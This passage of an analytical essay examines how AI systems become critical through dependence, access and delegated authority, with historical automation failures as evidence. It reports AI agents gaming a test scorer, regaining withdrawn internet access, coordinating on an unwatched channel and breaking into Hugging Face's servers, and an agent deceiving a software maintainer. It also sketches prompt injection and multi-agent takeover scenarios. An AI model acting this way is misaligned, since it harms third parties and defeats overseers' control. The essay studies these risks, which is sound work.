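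JPMorgan's failure on 16 November was milder. Business Standard's *What we know about the online banking disruption affecting US customers* explains that transactions slowed and that customers of other banks noticed only when paying or being paid by someone at Chase. Emerson's second variable accounts for this. A Citigroup customer has many ways to send money, but if the recipient banks with Chase, the payment has to reach Chase. Transactions were back to normal by the evening, and Hürriyet Daily News' *Chase, United restore services after technical outages* (2026) quotes the bank insisting that the problem was "not a systemic issue".

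In the two larger cases, earlier trouble-free operation had not revealed the problem. Microsoft's defect had been in service worldwide for over three months, and technicians had installed the same kind of router across the FAA network at least 68 times without trouble. Spare equipment also helped less than one might expect. The switch that overloaded Microsoft's gateway was part of the company's normal precautions against outages, and the flood in the FAA network travelled along a backup copper line.

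People nevertheless recovered from all three outages. About 3,500 aircraft already in the air landed safely because some radio frequencies and radar feeds kept working. Microsoft found no business messages permanently lost, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026). The outages show that a system without authority can be critical for a day, but they are weak evidence that dependence leads to anything permanent.

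People notice within minutes when a router fails, but an AI adviser that goes wrong may still answer every question, so people who depend on it may follow its advice for months before they discover the problem.

### Removing a model that is already in use

The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense involves a customer that wants to stop using a supplier, whereas Microsoft's customers wanted their service back. Anthropic's Claude was the first leading model the department used on classified networks. Early in 2026 the department demanded that its AI suppliers permit any lawful use of their models. Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons.

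On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products at once, but allowed the Defense Department six months to phase them out. The defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can bar it from military contracts. CBS News then reported that an internal memo set a 180-day limit and permitted exceptions only for critical missions with no viable alternative. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in San Francisco provisionally suspended the measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation while it considered the case.

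The government could cancel Anthropic's permission in an afternoon, while it expected replacing the model to take until the end of August. We would expect that gap if the department had become dependent on Claude, and the memo's test for exceptions is nearly the same as Emerson's second variable. But the six months may also reflect ordinary caution about changing software on classified systems, and we can't tell from the length of a deadline how much work would have stopped without Claude.

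The department also quickly reached an agreement with OpenAI for classified work, as Emerson would predict of the weaker side in a relationship. In most other respects the department was the stronger side, because a government can threaten a company's contracts with everyone else and Anthropic could make no comparable threat. Anthropic's managers held whatever power the supplier had and used it to defend the terms of a contract, while Claude had no say in the matter.

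### Access that nobody meant as authority

An AI system can gain operational access without being granted authority and without anyone depending on it. Suppose a small company installs an AI agent to book meeting rooms. Setting up a restricted account would take the technician an afternoon, so he connects the agent with his own administrator login. The agent can now read every employee's email, reset passwords and delete accounts. Nobody has authorized it to do any of this, and if it disappeared, employees would book rooms themselves.

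The agent can access far more than it is authorised to use, and an outsider could exploit that by sending an invitation with hidden text telling it to forward the finance director's messages. In this kind of attack, called prompt injection, someone plants text in material that an AI system reads, and the system follows it as an instruction. The company would have a serious breach through a system that its managers would have described as a booking tool.

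Access is the easiest of the three to take away, since the technician can change his password in a minute, but he has to know that he needs to. Credentials get copied into scripts and shared between programs, and an AI system may find credentials that nobody issued to it. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, they used exposed credentials and other security weaknesses to run code on dozens of servers, according to IBTimes UK. A register of the access OpenAI had granted would not have included those servers.

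### How the routes combine

The three routes tend to reinforce one another. At the electricity company described earlier, engineers consult a language model and must approve every switching operation. The model's suggestions are nearly always right, so the engineers approve them faster and check them less closely, as Aghion and Tirole's principal would. Managers see that approval has become a formality and connect the model directly to the switches to save time. The company stops training engineers to plan the operations themselves, and as their skill fades, it loses the ability to work without the model. Years later, somebody rewrites the rulebook to give the model formal authority. This step is the most likely to attract public debate, but it changes very little in practice.

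To undo this, the company can restore the old rule in a day and disconnect the switches in an hour, but it also has to find people who can plan the operations, which is harder. If it only restores the rule, an engineer will again approve whatever the model proposes.

Sienicki and Sienicki point out that delegation alone does not amount to disempowerment, because people may retain effective decision rights, replacement options and institutions able to revise the arrangement. Holding decision rights is not enough if they have no effect. The electricity company's engineers had decision rights throughout, but by the end those rights no longer affected what happened to the switches.

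Risk assessments are more likely to miss dependence than formal authority or operational access. A lawyer can look up who has the right to decide, and a security auditor can list credentials, although the list may be incomplete. Capability tests don't measure dependence, because one office may be unable to work without a model that another barely uses. Organisations do plan for outages, and the British hospitals had paper to fall back on, but such plans don't cover the times when the system is working and everybody follows it.

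A company can measure both kinds of reliance without much effort. It could have its engineers decide a sample of cases before they see the model's answers, then check how often they change their minds and whether they were right to. It could also switch the model off for a day, at a time it chooses, and see what stops working.

Dependence also complicates premise 2, that people hand over most of the power that AI systems hold. People do hand it over, in the sense that no system takes it from them. But the electricity company's engineers gave up control of the grid without ever choosing to, by approving several thousand suggestions that looked fine.

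## Whether a capable system must be given authority or could take it

The electricity company lost control of its grid through the actions of its own staff. Premise 2 of the delegation argument is that AI systems get most of their power this way. If that is false, a company could refuse to delegate any authority and still lose its grid to a system that got in by itself.

### Keeping power from a capable system

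Narayanan and Kapoor argue for premise 2 in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They think the word "intelligence" conflates capability with power, and they define power as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern people are biologically almost the same as their distant ancestors, but they can change the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. On this view, an AI system could be extremely capable and still have little power if people denied it the means to act.

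Narayanan and Kapoor break the feared catastrophe into two causal steps, in which growing capability gives AI systems more power and more power then leads to loss of control. They accept that capability will probably keep growing indefinitely. They say people who fear superintelligence are pessimistic about blocking the first step and therefore work on alignment, so that systems with enormous power will use it well. Narayanan and Kapoor have little faith in alignment and would block the first step instead.

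Narayanan and Kapoor base much of their confidence on how organisations adopt technology, giving a system access to consequential decisions only after it has worked reliably on less important ones. They imagine a robot told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal, its owners would shut it down and redesign it, so it would never reach a more responsible job. Companies also have a commercial reason to keep control, because badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth using. Engineers can limit a system's access, monitor it and install automatic cut-outs. Narayanan and Kapoor don't rely on a person approving every action, because they think that usually either leads the person to approve without checking or makes the system lose out to a less safe competitor.

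The argument also depends on the claim that AI will not be meaningfully more capable than people who work with AI's help. If so, a system trying to get around its restrictions faces defenders about as able as it is. If not, restrictions that hold against today's models may fail against later ones. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that in chess, a person working with a program can hardly do better than defer to it, but they expect few real-world tasks to be like chess. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, partly because its capabilities are classified, so their argument doesn't cover one of the three high-stakes settings that Stix and colleagues identified.

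### Why Yudkowsky and Soares think the route is irrelevant

Yudkowsky and Soares reply to this kind of view in *What if AI is developed only slowly*, another page of the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say they are predicting the endpoint of AI development, not the path to it. AI might become truly dangerous within six months, or the field might stall for years. Either way, they argue, AI keeps improving, people cannot improve themselves fast enough to keep up, and more and more power goes to AIs. In their view, the point of no return comes when any collection of AIs could take the planet's resources for itself. After that, the future goes well only if some part of that collection cares deeply about people.

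This reply is compatible with premise 2. If AI slowly integrates with society, most of the power AIs gain could be power that people gave them. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that this makes any difference. They are right that a set of AIs able to seize the planet's resources is equally dangerous whether it was given its power or took it. But how AIs get that power affects whether people can prevent it. If AIs can get it only through delegation, people could stop delegating. So Yudkowsky and Soares must also claim either that people won't stop, perhaps because their competitors wouldn't, or that stopping won't help because the systems can take whatever power they lack.

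Grace, Young and Hart combine similar claims in AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*. In this argument, people allocate most decisions to AI systems because the systems make better decisions, and the systems can often also manipulate situations to make decisions that nobody allocated to them. Grace, Young and Hart list the counterargument that people don't generally seem to lose power by possessing software far superior to them, even when it makes many decisions on their behalf. This is a fair answer to the point about allocated decisions, but it doesn't address manipulation, because a chess program never tries to get access that its owner has withheld.

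### Four kinds of decisive advantage

Yudkowsky and Soares refer to "any collection" of AIs, which could mean one system or thousands. In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, Carlsmith distinguishes four ways AI systems could hold a decisive strategic advantage, and the four depend on delegation to different degrees.

| Kind of advantage | What a takeover would require | Part played by economic and military integration |
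|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent tries to take over | Smallest; the agent might instead copy or improve itself very fast |
| Coordinated | Several agents try together, and are able to coordinate | Largest; people rely on AI agents to hold other AI agents in check |
| Short-term correlated | Many agents seek power within a short period, without coordinating | Considerable; one shock can affect many agents in important positions |
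| Long-term correlated | Many agents seek power over a long period, without coordinating | Similar, but people have time to correct each case |

Integration matters most for coordinated advantages. Suppose a company builds Agent A, and only other powerful agents can stop it from taking over, so people put Agents B, C and D in charge of cybersecurity, oversight and defence. That may remove A's unilateral advantage, but all four agents could now take over if they cooperated. Delegating authority to other agents is the obvious defence against a unilateral advantage, but it tends to create a coordinated one.

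Carlsmith doesn't think this result is inevitable. People and non-agentic tools could do some of the guarding. The agents would also need to coordinate, and they might have no channel that people aren't watching. He considers research on AI coordination neglected, and thinks preventing such coordination may be an important line of defence against systems only somewhat more capable than people.

The correlated kinds of takeover need no communication between AI systems. A war or natural disaster could improve many systems' chances of seizing power at once, or one system's visible attempt could prompt others to join in. A wave of such attempts would do more harm if AI systems already held important positions in armies and companies. If two systems act six months apart, however, people may have regained full control before the second one starts. In Carlsmith's example of an uncoordinated takeover,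 agents escape from AI companies and copy themselves onto server farms in different countries, so even the correlated kinds don't strictly require integration.

Premise 2 is weakest when one system has a unilateral advantage, because a system that can outgrow everyone else needs very little from them. Carlsmith thinks people should try to prevent this by keeping the rest of the world strong relative to any one system. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, argues that the most radical forms of human disempowerment would require extremely strong AI empowerment, and that the case for expecting such empowerment is speculative. This is a reason to doubt the most extreme outcome, but a system could still do severe harm by taking control of far less than the whole world.

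### What people have to do first

A system could get power nobody meant it to have by using access left open by mistake, buying what it needs, persuading somebody to help, or breaking in. These routes differ in how much people must have done beforehand.

Access left open by mistake depends the most on human action. The agent that books meeting rooms had administrator access only because a technician took a shortcut, and the agent doesn't have to be especially capable to use that access.

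Buying requires money and a willing seller. The AI in Yudkowsky's scenario that bribes someone to mix proteins must already have funds, so either somebody gave it a budget or it got the money without authorisation. Buying is therefore mostly a way to turn a small delegation of authority into a different one. A firm that lets an agent spend $500 on office supplies may also have let it spend $500 on a stranger's help. The stranger chose to take the job but may not know that the client is an AI system.

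Persuasion requires somebody to agree. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest, because they think human persuaders are already near the limit of what is possible. They discount a set of tests in which participants who gave in lost at most a small sum, such as a £20 bonus that went to charity, because people often donate voluntarily. By that reasoning, settling the question would require a test in which people have something serious to lose, as an administrator does when a stranger asks her for a password.

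A system could also persuade the people who decide what to delegate. AI Impacts quotes a passage in which Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares humanity to an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. The child can hardly tell from interviews, trials and references which applicants are honest and which are good at appearing honest. The child will have handed over the company whoever gets the job, so Premise 2 would be true in this case but would not protect the child.

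An AI system that takes authority by breaking in needs the least from people, because nobody has to grant it access or agree to anything. It does need some connection to its target and a weakness along the way, which raises the question of whether people who leave weaknesses in their software have given it any authority.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The behavior of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is practical evidence on whether a capable system must be given authority or could take it. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. Each agent was supposed to work alone in an isolated environment and break into a target program through one specified weakness. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) used about 1,300 transcripts and a large archive of messages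 to reconstruct what the agents did.

ExploitGym's creators estimate that about 30 to 40 per cent of the targets cannot be broken into through the specified weakness. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat the automatic scorer, and while doing so they discovered one another on a shared internal service. From 8 July, roughly 1,200 agents used the service to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent became a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments. The investigators sampled the work of 30 agents at random and found that nine had received tasks that could be traced back to the coordinator.

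On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. Over the next day the agents broke into the company's servers to look for records of other test runs that might show how the scorer worked. About 700 agents took part, including more than 90 per cent of the 533 that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack. The agents ran their own code on 41 production servers, gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July.

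In their written reasoning, agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. They joined because they expected it to help the shared effort to cheat, and because they were generally inclined to help other agents. Much of that effort was misdirected, since the agents spent days trying to defeat a check that OpenAI's scorer did not perform. They never found a general way past it during the period investigated.

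Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and far too many transcripts to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They noticed no lies in its work but are not confident they would have caught any. Under an agreement with OpenAI, they did not examine whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. The basic facts of the intrusion are well supported, since OpenAI's own account agrees with them, but the conclusions about motives are less certain.

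### Taken by the agents or left open by people

On one reading, the agents took access that nobody had granted. Hugging Face had delegated nothing to them, and OpenAI had told them to use only the specified weakness. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls their actions misaligned with the goals of their tasks.

Events before the attack also support this reading. In late June, agents in an earlier ExploitGym run had gained administrator control of the same shared service, and they kept it until the service crashed on 4 July. The next day, OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses it knew about. It restarted the tests on 7 July. Within about two days, agents had found a previously unknown flaw and regained the internet access that OpenAI had tried to withdraw.

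The agents also turned a service that was not designed for communication into the kind of unsupervised channel that Carlsmith hoped AI systems might lack. Cotra wrote afterwards that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). Her figure is an impression that depends heavily on her expectation that capabilities will advance extremely fast. The agents were pursuing better scores and had no plan to take power.

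On the other reading, people made the attack possible through a series of choices. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards used in its public products so that the test would reveal everything the models could do. It had also given many agents the same credentials for the shared service. Agents had been leaving each other messages there since May, and around the end of that month an internal team noticed some of this activity, along with forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. Users of Hugging Face had left their credentials where anyone could find them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's later admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

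Both readings get the facts right but differ over what counts as handing over power. OpenAI delegated a task to its agents and gave them tools for it. But a Hugging Face user who accidentally published a password did not give OpenAI's agents permission to use it. If every software flaw counts as a human decision to hand over power, premise 2 can never be false, because people write all the software and some of it will always have flaws.

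A careful operator using methods already known at the time would probably have prevented the intrusion. OpenAI could have stopped the tests in June, or kept the agents off the shared service until it understood how they had taken it over. OpenAI also believes its production guardrails would have flagged the activity as unsafe. But the flaw was unknown, so no operator could have listed it among the things it had granted the agents, and OpenAI was not unusually careless by industry standards. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta both disclosed in the following weeks that their own models had hacked real systems during testing before release.

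### Ten runs out of 122

A smaller incident occurred at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, fifteen days after Hugging Face shut the agents out. On 28 July, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test, 17 of them in runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for others. In the most serious sequence, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get the maintainer of a real software project to accept its code. AISI called it the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained and potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so. The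 maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

These agents had far less access to take for themselves than OpenAI's, because AISI had already connected them to the open internet. AISI explains in its *Incident Report* that it deliberately tests models this way and with some safety filters off. The agents then used the internet in ways AISI did not want. The law firm Pinsent Masons lists five possible contributing factors, including that AISI had not explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. AISI accepts that its choices enabled the behaviour "to some degree", but it was surprised by how proactive the agents were.

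Those choices can't be the whole explanation, because agents took no such action in 112 of the runs. If the seven models had similar numbers of runs, the concentration of these actions in Mythos 5 also suggests that the model made a large difference. The same test conditions can be fairly safe with one model and unsafe with another, so an operator deciding how much access to grant has to know something about the system receiving it.

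Both incidents are a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that systems must first prove themselves in less critical settings. The agents were in such a setting, yet they still targeted people outside the test. Unlike the imaginary robot's bad behaviour, theirs did not lead to immediate shutdown and redesign. When OpenAI discovered on 5 July that agents had taken over its internal service, it fixed the known problems and resumed testing two days later. It shut down the research model that was mainly responsible only after the attack on Hugging Face.

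The defences Narayanan and Kapoor prefer did somewhat better. They want people to protect the things a misbehaving system might attack, because they don't trust protections inside the model. Hugging Face ended the intrusion into its own systems and the software maintainer rejected the suspicious code, though neither had any control over the models.

### What remains of premise 2

The second half of premise 2, that systems do not take power, is false for operational access. OpenAI's agents took access that a company had not given them, after OpenAI had tried to block their way out.

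But access is only one of the three routes to a critical position, and the other two, dependence and recognised authority, are much harder to take by force. The agents briefly had administrator-level control over parts of Hugging Face's systems, but nobody there depended on them or had to obey them. An intruder can copy a company's files in an afternoon, but it can't make the staff unable to work without it, and it can't gain a recognised right to decide unless it deceives the people who can grant one.

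A narrower version of premise 2 fits the evidence better. People hand over most of the power that AI systems hold for long, but systems can take further access for short periods, starting from whatever people have connected them to. This version still supports the delegation argument, because the systems that can do the most lasting harm are likely to be ones that people rely on. It does not support the claim that a system nobody has put in charge of anything can do no serious damage, because five days inside a power grid could be enough for a disaster, even if the operator then regained control.

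It also describes only the systems that existed in mid-2026. In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR found that agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish hard tasks. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agents that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. The agents in July also had a short-term goal. If agents began to collect access for its own sake and hide it for later use, premise 2 would be considerably weaker, because short periods of access could add up.

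The most direct measure is how long systems keep what they take. In July the agents lost their access soon after the people responsible recognised the problem, but OpenAI first detected suspicious activity on 19 July, 11 days after its agents had reached the internet. Nobody would count a system that hid successfully, so the absence of known longer cases is only weak evidence that none exist. A single clear case could refute even the narrow version of the claim if an operator followed good practice, a system still broke out and gained control of something people need, and determined efforts to remove it failed.

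## How earlier automated systems gained authority step by step

OpenAI's agents kept access to Hugging Face's servers for a few days, but software that people install deliberately can keep its position for decades. Some of it has caused enough damage that official inquiries have reconstructed how it gained that position. Their findings can be used to test premise 3, that people hand over power in many steps, each attractive at the time.

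If the premise is right, we would expect authority to grow in roughly this order:

1. The system advises and a person decides.
2. The advice becomes the default, so a person needs a reason to reject it.
3. People handle only the exceptions.
4. The system acts without approval.
5. The manual fallback disappears, because nobody has kept the staff, skills or records it needs.

Aghion and Tirole's model of formal and real authority explains why the second step is tempting, since checking a good adviser's recommendations is rarely worth the effort. Historical cases could still contradict this sequence, for example if a system acted alone from its first day or if one official knowingly gave it all its authority at once. The software in the four failures below was far simpler than a language model, so its capability can't explain much of the harm.

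### An average that became a debt

Australia's Robodebt scheme followed the sequence most closely. For years, the Department of Human Services had compared the income that benefit recipients declared with the income their employers reported to the tax office. A mismatch only gave a compliance officer a reason to check the file, contact the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, ask the employer for details. Each year, officers reviewed the files with the largest discrepancies, about 20,000 in all, according to the royal commission's overview, which *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces.

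In 2015 the department ran pilots in which officers still handled the cases but treated the employer's figure as correct unless the recipient disproved it. In September 2016 it fully launched an online version and began sending 20,000 notices a week, as many as its officers had previously reviewed in a year. If a recipient gave no satisfactory answer, software calculated a debt and the department began collecting it. The planned savings depended on keeping staff out of the process, so the department deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number out of its letters.

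The calculation averaged a person's annual income over 26 fortnights. Suppose a student earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half, truthfully declaring no income. The employer reports $13,000 for the year, which averages $500 a fortnight, so the student appears to have hidden $500 in every fortnight on benefits. Australian law bases entitlement on what a person actually earned in each fortnight, so the student owes nothing. By late January 2017 the department had raised debts from averages against 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system.

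Robodebt doesn't fit neatly with the idea that nobody ever decides to make a system critical. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) recounts that a cabinet committee approved the scheme on 25 March 2015. But the proposal before the committee didn't mention averaging, and it falsely claimed that the way officials assessed income would stay the same. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might conflict with the law. The commission found that one senior official intentionally misled colleagues helping to prepare the proposal, and that another intentionally misled the ombudsman who investigated the scheme in 2017. The ombudsman concluded that the system was operating lawfully, and it ran for more than two further years. Ministers therefore made one large decision without knowing what they were authorising, and some of the people involved were deceived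 into dependence rather than drifting into it as Premise 3 describes.

The government stopped raising debts from averages alone in November 2019 and cancelled the existing ones the following year, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* reports that 526,000 people had received debt notices by then. At the old rate, officers would have needed 26 years to review that many files. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the commission's view that removing the human element was "a key factor in the harm it did". Removing it did increase the scale of the harm, but officers in the 2015 pilots relied on the same data, and the averaging was unlawful whether a person or a computer did it.

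The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. It also recommended that departments publish their algorithms and give people a clear way to seek review. Three years later, the government had only just asked the attorney-general to lead work on such a framework, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. In the meantime, it had made a tool for classifying older people's care needs compulsory, and human assessors could not override the result.

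### Accounts that courts presumed correct

Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system, produced figures that influenced decisions, but people made all of those decisions, including those that led to about 1,000 wrongful prosecutions.

In 1999, the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. Most branches belonged to self-employed subpostmasters, who had to cover any shortfall for which they were responsible. Defects in the software made money appear to be missing when it wasn't. Subpostmasters had been able to go back through the old paper accounts, but Horizon held the only complete set of accounts, and they could see only part of the data behind a figure they disputed. The Post Office generally treated Horizon's figure as correct and demanded the money, and it often prosecuted subpostmasters itself.

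A change in the law made Horizon's figures even harder to dispute. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement, which many lawyers thought cumbersome and of little use. Courts then presumed that a computer had worked correctly unless somebody produced evidence that it hadn't. A subpostmaster who disputed the figures therefore had to find evidence of a fault in software that only Fujitsu and the Post Office could examine.

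Horizon did its worst damage without going much further than the second step of the sequence, in which advice becomes the default. Some subpostmasters went to prison and others lost their homes or businesses. The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* reports that the public inquiry's first volume found a "real possibility" that 13 people killed themselves because of what happened to them. An auditor, a prosecutor and a jury could each have rejected Horizon's figure, but each had reason to think someone else had checked it.

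The High Court ruled in 2019 that the original version of Horizon was unreliable, and in 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions in a single act. By 30 September 2026 claimants had received about £1.73 billion, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. The official account of how the disaster developed is still incomplete. The inquiry's chair, Williams (2026), wrote in July in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* that the remaining five volumes were some months from publication, so the evidence on who knew what may change. In 2025, more than five years after the ruling, the Post Office was still running its branches on a later version of Horizon because it had not managed to replace the system.

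### A flight-control system that outgrew its first design

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and in some manoeuvres they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose back down by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail.

MCAS did not go through the first three steps, since Boeing designed it from the start to act without the pilots, but Boeing later expanded what it could do. At first it operated only in rare high-speed manoeuvres, when two different kinds of sensor both indicated a problem, and it could move the stabiliser by 0.6 degrees. Boeing then found that the aircraft also needed help at low speeds, where the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect. In 2016 its engineers raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and stopped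 requiring the second kind of sensor. From then on, one faulty external sensor could activate MCAS, and MCAS could activate again after the pilots had corrected it.

Boeing relied on 737 Max pilots to catch any malfunction of MCAS, an automated flight-control system, but had left the system out of their manual. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* lists this reliance among the findings of a congressional investigation. Boeing assumed that a crew would recognise the problem and react within about four seconds, although one of its test pilots had needed more than ten in a simulator.

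The first crash, in Indonesia in October 2018, killed 189 people, and the second, in Ethiopia the following March, killed 157, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Boeing, FAA failures to blame for 737 MAX crashes*. Before the second crash, Boeing had sent airlines instructions for shutting off the motor that moves the stabiliser. The Ethiopian crew shut it off, but the aircraft was by then flying too fast for them to use the manual fallback, which was to turn the stabiliser by hand.

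The Democratic majority of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote the report *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's accompanying summary, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), blamed faulty engineering assumptions, a lack of openness among Boeing's managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The FAA had delegated part of that oversight by letting Boeing employees carry out certification tasks on its behalf.

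Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft in March 2019, and the FAA did not let it fly again until November 2020. MCAS is still on board, but Boeing removed most of the authority it had given the system in 2016. MCAS now compares two sensors, activates only once per event, and never moves the stabiliser further than the pilots can counteract by pulling on the control column.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

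Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, a router called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent these to stock exchanges without anyone approving them. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, describes what went wrong. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

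Nobody at Knight promoted SMARS from adviser to decision-maker in the period the SEC describes. The firm's staff made a series of small technical changes instead:

- In 2003 they stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
- In 2005 they moved the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.
- In July 2012 they installed new code, which reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and no second person checked.

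When the market opened on 1 August 2012, the eighth server responded to the reused signal by running Power Peg. Without its counter, the function kept sending orders long after it had filled the customers' requests. SMARS turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions.

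Knight's staff had several chances to stop the faulty trading. An internal system sent them 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. Senior staff saw the positions building up on a monitoring screen. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so engineers tried to repair the system while it was still trading. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers began running Power Peg too.

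The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit that no software enforced. SMARS had permission to fill customers' orders, but it had access to billions of dollars of the firm's credit, an amount that apparently nobody had ever chosen.

Knight paid a $12 million penalty and agreed to hire an independent consultant to review its controls (SEC, 2013). By then it had lost its independence in a merger with another trading firm. Knight had received an earlier warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after staff mistakenly left test data in a live system. It fixed that system but did not ask whether others could fail in a similar way.

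### How well the sequence fits

Only Robodebt went through most of the five steps in order. Horizon stopped at an early step, while MCAS and SMARS acted on their own from the start. The cases best support the part of premise 3 that says the steps were small and attractive. Reusing an old signal saved work, extending MCAS solved a handling problem, and repealing a rule of evidence shortened trials. Each system became critical because of where people had put it and what they stopped checking. Robodebt is the only case where we can point to a meeting at which somebody approved the whole result, and the ministers at that meeting had a false description of it.

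The order of the steps does not reliably show how dangerous a system is. An organisation that worried only about systems acting without approval would have judged Horizon safe. It would also have missed the changes at Knight, because they did not expand what anyone thought SMARS was for.

Any such list of steps involves some hindsight. Knight's staff must have made thousands of other small changes between 2003 and 2012, and we know about these three because they turned out to matter. Investigators can always trace the steps that led to a disaster, but that doesn't mean the people who took them could have foreseen it.

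### When people kept the decision

Nuclear early warning is the best-known case of states withholding authority from a machine that seemed reliable enough to have it. On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had entered the live warning system. Officers checked with the radar and satellite stations, which had detected no missiles, and concluded within minutes that the warning was false.

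On 26 September 1983 a new Soviet satellite system falsely reported the launch of one American missile and then four more, probably because of sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, that ground radar had not confirmed the launches and that he didn't fully trust the new equipment. Petrov had no power to launch anything, and we can't know what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack.

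In both incidents the software had reached the first step, and people stopped it there. The American officers could check sensors that didn't depend on the faulty computer, whereas a jury in a Horizon trial had only Horizon to go on. Petrov knew his system was new and might be wrong. The pilots of the first 737 MAX to crash had never heard of MCAS. The right to decide would have been much less useful to the officers without independent evidence, or to Petrov without his doubt.

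People can make the wrong decision even with good evidence. In July 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship's computer system had correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing, but members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them. Like the officers in Colorado, the captain kept the authority to decide, but he would have done better to check what the computer had recorded.

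### Automation that holds authority safely

The four cases in this section are all failures because governments don't set up royal commissions into software that works. They show how authority can grow before a disaster, but not how often such growth ends in one. Estimating that would require a count of all the systems that people have given authority in the same way, and nobody has made one.

Many automated systems hold great authority and cause little trouble. A protective relay on a power grid measures the current and voltage on a line. If the readings indicate a fault, such as a fallen cable, the relay opens a circuit breaker and cuts the line off, often in less than a tenth of a second. No one approves this first, because the equipment might burn out before an engineer could read the message. Grids have many thousands of relays, and each can cut off power to homes, factories or hospitals.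 Systems that shut down nuclear reactors and stop trains at red signals work similarly.

Relays are safe mainly because engineers limit what they can do. A relay can disconnect a line, which is usually the safer state for a line with a fault, and people can reconnect it afterwards. It responds to a few physical quantities, so engineers can feed it the readings of every kind of fault they expect and see whether it trips. Each relay protects a limited stretch of the grid, and another relay backs it up if it fails. Relays also didn't displace any human skill, because people could never do the job fast enough by hand.

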